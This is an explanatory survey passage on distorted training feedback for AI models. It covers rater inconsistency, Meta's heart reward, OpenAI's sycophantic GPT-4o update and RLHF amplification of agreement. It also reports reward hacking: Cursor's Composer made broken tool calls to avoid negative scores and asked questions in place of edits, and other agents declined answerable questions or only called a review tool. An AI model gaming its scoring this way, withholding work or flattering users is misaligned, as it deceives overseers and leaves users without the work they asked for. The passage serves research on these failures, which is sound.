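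### Choices that raters do not recognise

When a rater's choice depends on her state at the time, asking her to confirm or explain it afterwards is a poor check, as *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown the rival answer and praised it as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

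Psychologists call this choice blindness. It does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because Wu made the swaps afterwards and showed only one answer, without a label. Some explanations still matched the answer the participant had chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. But a sensible explanation evidently doesn't prove that the recorded choice is the one the rater made.

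Context can also change what automated judges say about their choices, even though they don't get tired. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models had given a choice without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu stated a model's choice correctly but pressed it to switch, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Wu did not test the strongest models of 2026.

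Wu also trained reward models on labels with some of the choices reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. Halving the average gap between scores for chosen and rejected answers took 16% reversed labels in the small model and 33% in a larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate did much more damage than reversing the 30% that were easiest. This matters because fatigue or mood is most likely to change a rater's choice when the answers are close.

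Some raters may have no settled opinion for fatigue, mood or inattention to distort. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from preferences that people construct on the spot, answers they give without holding any opinion, and artefacts of the way the question is asked. Using two collections of human feedback, they found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

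The effects of inconsistent annotators therefore don't simply cancel out. But the figures don't show that the verdicts left after removing them are more accurate, or that fatigue caused the inconsistency. Removing people also changes whose values count. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test even if the developer meant something else.

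### Labels over hours, days and weeks

The most extensive measurements of drift during a sitting come from university marking, not RLHF. Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied a platform that lists students' work by surname. Work graded later received lower marks and less polite comments. Georgetown University's *Unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the difference at 3 to 4 points out of 100. When graders worked from Z to A, students early in the alphabet received the lower marks, which suggests that grading order is the cause. Students graded later also complained more. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign of poorer grading, although lower marks alone could explain the complaints.

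Besides getting tired, graders may compare each piece of work with the one before it. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets that the preceding item affected the next label or score. Such effects can matter for training. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that systematic skews in human feedback reduced agents' performance in Atari games by up to 98%. However, harshness that affects both answers equally in a side-by-side comparison would cancel out.

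Over longer periods the evidence is mixed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

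The best predictor of agreement among the three students was the time between the first and last label on a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. How fast the students worked did not predict agreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that academic deadlines spread the later work over more days. But all three students labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, which would seldom happen if they were working separately. They may have been sitting together, which could have inflated their early agreement.

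*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found no such decline among long-term crowd workers, whose accuracy fell by an insignificant 1.5% on average. These workers may have stopped when they felt tired, which a contractor with a quota cannot always do.

A rater's judgments can also shift more between days than within a day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), an annotator marked 5.6% of one group of items as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch.

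### Breaks, shuffled order and second ratings

There is only weak evidence that giving tired raters breaks improves their judgments. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* tested short breaks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that workers stayed longer with them when batches took hours. A meta-analysis described by the British Psychological Society found only a small, non-significant effect of such breaks on performance in cognitive tasks. The effect on clerical tasks was larger but came from two studies. A developer could also assign work according to raters' current mood and fatigue, as *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes. Its simulations assumed that fatigue worsens performance by 2% or 4%.

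Pei and colleagues recommend grading in random order, so that the same students don't always get the harsher grades given late in a session. For a developer comparing two models, random order spreads the late ratings over both. It does not remove a bias towards one kind of answer. In the bereavement example, tired raters favour reassurance whenever they see it, so the 53% would stay the same in any order.

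Having a rater judge the same item twice can reveal unstable judgments, provided the rater's condition has had time to change. A rater who is equally tired both times may repeat the same mistake. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Strong preferences stayed the same in 73.9% of cases and slight ones in 58.6%, which is not far above chance, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

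By contrast, every repeated rating in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even after a substantial delay and with the answers in reverse order. Those annotators were judging how similar two answers were, and such judgments may be more stable than preferences. A changed rating also doesn't show why it changed. To link the change to fatigue, a developer would have to check whether rested raters, when they repeat the labels, change late-session labels more often than early ones.

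That comparison needs timestamps, which take little effort to record but are easy to overinterpret. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long its annotators spent on each of 60 pairs of stories. It kept the ratings of an unusually fast reader partly because that reader's pace stayed steady. Since Abdulmumin and colleagues found no connection between speed and agreement, a steady pace is weak evidence of consistent judgment.

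These remedies work less well if the learner's own output puts the rater in that state. A rested rater who returns to a forty-page answer will be tired again by the end, and a joke may amuse her a second time. The tunnel-report test suits this case better, especially if the developer randomly assigns raters to read different outputs before they all mark the same unrelated item. If one group marks that item more generously, the output they read has probably affected them.

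## Chatbots trained on users' hearts and thumbs-up

Paid raters judge everything they are assigned, but users of a commercial chatbot react only when they feel like it, which is seldom. Still, so many people use these products that their reactions add up to a large, free supply of feedback. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on this feedback and described the results.

### Meta's hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message to give it a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a reward partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

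The team collected a million messages, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the total, and trained a reward model to predict which messages had hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. In training, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 for all three versions, while predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

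| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The larger loss of helpfulness was 0.25 points on a score from a Bradley-Terry model. If the drop were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe this loss as 16%, but a percentage means little because the score has no natural zero.

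The most visible change was in tone. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their answers were about as long as before. One wished a user who expressed thanks "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

"Bye" became more common because people often give a heart as they leave, to end the conversation warmly. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user greeted it, it replied, "It was nice chatting with you." Another user kept typing gibberish and got a farewell nearly every time. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

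The extra goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. If goodbyes earned hearts at the same doubled rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or farewells without the word "bye".

The goodbyes are closest to the collection route, because users tend to give hearts when they are about to leave and the chatbot exploited that habit. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye in reply to a greeting would then presumably earn nothing. In practice, they limited the problem by lowering the weight on predicted hearts. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repetitive farewells, although "bye" had already become almost three times as common.

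### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

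OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect the result. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings-based reward contributed.

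The two accounts also leave some doubt about how new this training was. OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of teaching its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never before used this data as an additional reward. Lowe considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

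Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it because of their reactions. That trial measured thumbs and side-by-side preferences, so it could miss much the same faults as the new reward. Similarly, Meta's 0.95 correlation shows that the reward model predicts hearts, but not that hearts identify good answers.

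By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In training, it planned to put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs-up data.

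Rewarding a chatbot for users' satisfaction over several weeks could still favour flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one did, and the difference grew over time. They also kept rating their conversations as more helpful, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, people felt less understood by warm chatbots over time, so the trend may depend on whether a chatbot is merely friendly or also takes the user's side.

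### How a small taste for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the false belief in prompt $x$, and 0 if it corrects it. The starting model is $\pi_0$, the reward is $r$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training pursues reward relative to the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. (It is the reciprocal of the penalty strength $\lambda$ in the bereavement example.) If training reaches its optimum, the new policy is

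$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the starting model's average of $e^{\beta r}$. The change in the rate of agreement is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement grows if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have a higher value of $e^{\beta r}$ than its correcting ones. When $\beta$ is small, comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough.

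Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can only agree, which it does 20% of the time, or correct the user, which it does 80% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 55% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points. With $\beta = 10$, $e^{\beta r}$ is about 7.39 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. The covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (7.39 - 1) = 1.02$, and $Z$ is $0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.28$. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ shows that the rate of agreement rises by 45 percentage points, to 65%.

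| Training strength $\beta$ | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. The factor $0.2 \times 0.8$ also explains why a model that almost never agrees with the falsehood is fairly safe, since training has little agreement to amplify.

With more than two answers, stronger training can reverse the effect. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten is excellent and scores 3. Agreeing answers score higher on average, so weak training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises agreement from 20% to 23%. But at $\beta = 2$, the excellent corrections make up most of the answers, and agreement falls to 4%.

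Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with users' mistakes. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and to more correction on the rest.

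Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \kappa A, \qquad \kappa = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.2 points, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead and leaves agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training produces. Using the penalty requires a way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, and a learner may find errors in the detector. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite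 earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

### How strong the taste is

In October 2026, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues published *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which used a language model to grade how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human judgments. The two answers were equally agreeable in most pairs in two of the collections, and this was also the most common result in the third. When one answer was more agreeable, the paper's counts imply that people chose it 59% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries.

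Agreeing with the user is often right, so those figures overstate the problem. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a general claim that people teach models to flatter, and they recommend checking each kind of claim separately before training. But by the amplification formula, even a weak preference can matter if training optimizes strongly for it.

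Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is greater when people judge answers to their own prompts, since they may share the misconception in the prompt. Users who give hearts and thumbs-up are always judging answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's users also write their own prompts, so its high figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle it.

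Inappropriate agreement can also come from automated judges and from user profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges instructed to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with judges instructed to play those values down. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without any training.

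Users' approval may also level off as chatbots become more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the ordinary version. But the two versions told to be sycophantic did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. Similarly, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports little evidence that users' choices push AI towards more distorting sycophancy. In that experiment, talking to a measurably sycophantic model improved accuracy on average on questions with a correct answer.

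### Does flattery please or persuade?

A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up because it put her in a good mood (the state route) or because it agreed with her and so seemed more accurate (the belief route). She may also know the facts and value the support, in which case her rating is not a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that people reward flattering answers because they believe them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people considered personal conflicts with a chatbot's help. They rated sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and put more trust in the chatbots that gave them. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, they often described the flattering chatbots as fair and honest, and the effect was stronger when they saw the chatbot as objective. A chatbot that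 agrees with people can also give them misleading evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people trying to work out a hidden number rule became more confident over three rounds with an ordinary GPT model.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results point more towards pleasure. After 500 people had talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to cite objective advice. In another of their studies, people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for practical advice and new perspectives. Feeling understood isn't quite the same as being in a good mood, though, and a person may want to feel understood for its own sake.

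*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the explanations. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study's third experiment, which gave 1,183 people chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them, with or without facts. Validation drove people's enjoyment, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, so different parts of the same flattering answer can please and persuade.

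Enjoying a chatbot is not the same as rating its quality, though. People also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, so validation may have raised their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy too. Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and they call for an experiment that examines accuracy, agreement and style within the same interaction.

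Researchers could separate the routes by randomly varying these three features and adding two tests. The disclosure test would detect a false belief, and the tunnel-report test would detect a change of mood. If neither test showed an effect, people probably valued the support itself. None of the experiments described here included both tests.

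## A coding assistant that avoided being scored

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because goodbyes attracted hearts. A learner can also gain from outputs that attract no feedback at all, if the likely alternative is a bad score. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found two cases of this in Composer, the model that writes and edits code for its users. (SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

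### A new version every five hours

Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a codebase. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor also trains on live use because a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who directs the model is not. Training on live use means Cursor doesn't have to simulate that person.

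In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. It updates the model, tests it for significant regressions on benchmarks that include Cursor's own CursorBench, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained. Training on feedback about earlier versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

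Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live test and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The first two gains are small. If they are relative changes and 80% of edits persisted before, about 81.8% persisted afterwards. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error.

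### Broken calls that left no score

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a terminal command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Suppose success scores +1 and failure −1. If the learner has a 20% chance of success, attempting the task is worth

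$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

A broken call brings no penalty because Cursor discards the example. With these scores, the learner does better by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this "deliberately", but training can produce the behaviour without any plan and without rewarding broken calls. Training discards responses with broken calls, so it doesn't directly change their probability. On hard tasks, however, genuine attempts usually score below average and become less likely. Broken calls then become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 100%.

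In effect, the filter gives every discarded response the average score, which could make the problem grow. If the average over all scored tasks has risen to +0.4, a genuine attempt at a task with a 60% chance of success has an expected score of only +0.2, so training would discourage genuine attempts at that task too. Each hard task that drops out raises the average further. Cursor has not published how it calculates the average, so this may not have happened to Composer.

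The filter also makes the service look better than it is. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, 50 might be easy, with a 90% chance of success, and 50 hard, with a 20% chance.

| | Attempts every task | Breaks calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scored | 100 | 50 |
| Tasks completed | 55 | 45 |
| Recorded success rate | 55% | 90% |
| Recorded average score | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| True success rate | 55% | 45% |

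Users get ten fewer completed tasks, but a developer who tracks only the recorded success rate would see it rise by 35 points. The true success rate is the share of tasks scored multiplied by the recorded rate, here $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$.

This is the collection route, because no user's beliefs, preferences or mood need to change. The average score rises only because fewer bad results are recorded. It is also exploiting, since the discard rule already existed. To detect it, a developer has to keep the scores and also count the outputs that received none.

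### Questions in place of edits

In the second failure, Composer's responses were valid, but it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid being marked down for a bad edit by asking a question instead.

Suppose a user makes a clear request and Composer has a 40% chance of editing the code correctly. With the same scores as before, the edit is worth −0.2 and a question is worth 0. After the user answers, Composer faces the same risky edit and can ask another question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward. Without intervention, the rate of editing fell steeply.

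The behaviour could also have improved one of Cursor's measures of success. If Cursor calculates persistence per edit, a model that edits only when it is confident will have a higher share of edits that persist, even if it is no better at editing. In the example of 100 tasks, that share would rise from 55% to 90%. Cursor does not say how it calculates persistence or whether the editing rate changed during the Composer 1.5 test.

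Giving zero for doing nothing is sometimes the right choice. Cursor did so on purpose with Tab, its autocomplete model, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion is worth

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

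so the model should stay silent below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and users had fewer bad ones to ignore. Silence suits autocomplete because the programmer can simply keep typing. A user who has asked Composer for an edit still needs the edit.

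Designers must also choose how to score a suggestion that the user doesn't react to. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not accept it within ten seconds. Many benchmarks create the opposite problem by encouraging models to guess, because they give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes penalizing wrong answers so that guessing is worthwhile only above a stated level of confidence.

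Penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to decline almost every question, even when the penalty sets a sensible threshold for answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that gives +1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. The best policy under this rule is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% if $\lambda = 1$ and 90% if $\lambda = 9$. But training adjusts a model in small steps, and the same internal settings affect its decisions on many questions. If answering everything loses points on average, the losses on hard questions can teach the model to decline easy ones too.

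Meanwhile the average reward rises as the model declines more often. With a 30% success rate and $\lambda = 1$, answering everything averages −0.4 and declining everything averages 0. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model does not reliably prevent this. If the model answers with probability $a$, both the reward's push and the penalty's pull contain the factor $a(1-a)$. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both weaken as answers become rare. In experiments with language models, Che and colleagues found that within ten steps of this training, the models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

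A similar process might explain why Composer's editing fell so fast, but Cursor has not published enough about the reward to check. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a slide-making agent that avoided risky work even more completely. At one point in training, it called its review tool on all 35 turns. It made no slides and collected a total reward of 0.35, because reviewing always succeeded, while the more productive tools could fail and lose points.

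### Unfinished answers and malformed calls

The closest parallel to Composer's broken calls is in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes training a model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. In one run, about 40% of answers initially exceeded the limit and scored zero because they stopped before reaching a result. The researchers worried that this would teach the model to write shorter answers instead of better ones, so they tried leaving unfinished answers out of the scoring.

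Accuracy on finished answers rose, as the researchers had hoped. But the share of unfinished answers grew steadily and overall accuracy fell, which they say appeared to be "a form of reward hacking". The filter also didn't improve accuracy when they later raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, and they went back to penalizing unfinished answers. The model had gained by avoiding being scored, and because a program checked the results, there was no person for it to influence.

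Excluding unfinished answers from training can help if the filter is selective. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that coding models' outputs grew faster towards the length limit when training excluded more of these answers. Excluding all of them made performance rise quickly and then fall. The best results came from excluding only those that met further conditions, such as not repeating themselves.

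Cursor had considered a filter of this kind for its simulated training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team's small tests showed no benefit from excluding over-long attempts, and other researchers had found that this made outputs lengthen too quickly. The team therefore kept them.

Malformed tool calls can also spread when nobody discards them. In *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), they reached 94.3% of an agent's turns when the penalty was too small. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), the software replied to each malformed call with an error message and let the attempt continue, and small models often collapsed into making such calls after about 40 training steps. Both teams responded by ending an attempt at its first malformed call.

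These cases allow another explanation of Composer's behaviour. If a filter never penalizes broken calls, they could become more common on all kinds of tasks because training doesn't correct formatting errors. Cursor's explanation implies that they became more common specifically on tasks the model was likely to fail. The company could show this by publishing the rate of broken calls on easy and hard tasks, but its account includes only a chart of the editing rate over time and gives no rates for either failure in the text.

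### Two repairs and the users' part in them

Cursor fixed the first failure by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, it is worse than an attempt worth −0.6, or an attempt at any task with some chance of success.

This repair could be unfair to the learner if some calls fail because of a fault in Cursor's own systems. Zhang and colleagues allow for such faults by excluding an attempt if the environment failed to start or a service broke down, but they still score one that ran out of time or steps. On office tasks such an attempt gets zero, and on programming and terminal tasks it gets 80% of the score it would otherwise receive. The learner therefore can't deliberately avoid a score unless it can cause one of the excluded faults.

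For the second failure, Cursor says only that it changed the reward function to stabilize editing. One possible change is a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.2, editing would become worthwhile at a 40% chance of success instead of 50%, though a model could still ask too often below 40%. Cursor also tests for over-eager editing by measuring how a model responds when it should leave the code alone. A model that never edited would do well on that test, so Cursor needs other measures to catch models that edit too little.

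Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives models more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and are "less forgiving", so each trick effectively becomes a bug report. And if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

Both failures happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. A user whose task ended in a broken call may have been angry, but Cursor discarded the example, so that anger could not lower the score. Users' complaints help only if they affect the reward or reach someone who is watching another measure. Cursor noticed the drop in editing through monitoring but does not say how it discovered the broken calls.

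Monitoring can work in simulations too. While training Composer 2, the team noticed that the model left long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal. The team added rewards to correct such habits, without needing complaints from users.

The argument is stronger for tricks that depend on an unrealistic simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and tries tricks there to get more reward. Training on live use removes that opportunity, but broken calls and unnecessary questions worked in the real product.

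Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. If each version made 1% fewer edits than the one before, comparing neighbouring versions would show almost no change. After a week of five-hour cycles, the number of edits would be down by more than a quarter. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the drop.

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours, with users giving judgments less often and on complete results. A complete result should make a failed task easier to recognise, but each discarded judgment would remove hours of work from the record.

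## A model whose own answers skew the comparisons it is trained on

Composer kept some of its failures out of the record, but a model can skew even a complete record, because the answers that evaluators compare in RLHF usually come from the model being trained. Suppose its good answers tend to share an irrelevant feature that its bad ones lack. Evaluators who honestly choose the better answer will usually choose the one with the feature. The software records which answer won but not why, so the reward model may learn to reward both quality and the feature.

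Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee named this problem "alignment tampering" in their 2026 paper of the same name. They deliberately built a model with such a pairing, and standard training then spread the feature to all its answers.

### One choice, two explanations

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ambiguity with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can predict all the choices from colour alone, and may later prefer a small red box to a large blue one. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, and repeating the same kind of comparison never separates size from colour.

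Features that usually, but not always, occur together also cause problems. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on choices that depended on an answer's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions. They then tested the models on pairs in which these two qualities tended to conflict. When the qualities were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% on familiar kinds of pairs and 64.5% on the conflicting ones. When their correlation in training was 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% and 57.8%. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would see a drop of 1.7 percentage points and miss the drop of 6.7 points on conflicting pairs.

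### A model built to say "AI"

Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate two kinds of answer. The good answers were accurate and safe, and used the word "AI" in every sentence after the first. The bad answers left the word out and told the user to do something harmful, without a warning. The researchers tried to confine this behaviour to prompts containing "can you", as an attacker might. The resulting model used "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to such prompts and 11.8% of its answers to others.

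They then had the model write four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a pair. As a check, 20 people chose the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts.

| Best answer | Worst answer | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "AI" | No "AI" | 41.21% | 36.05% |
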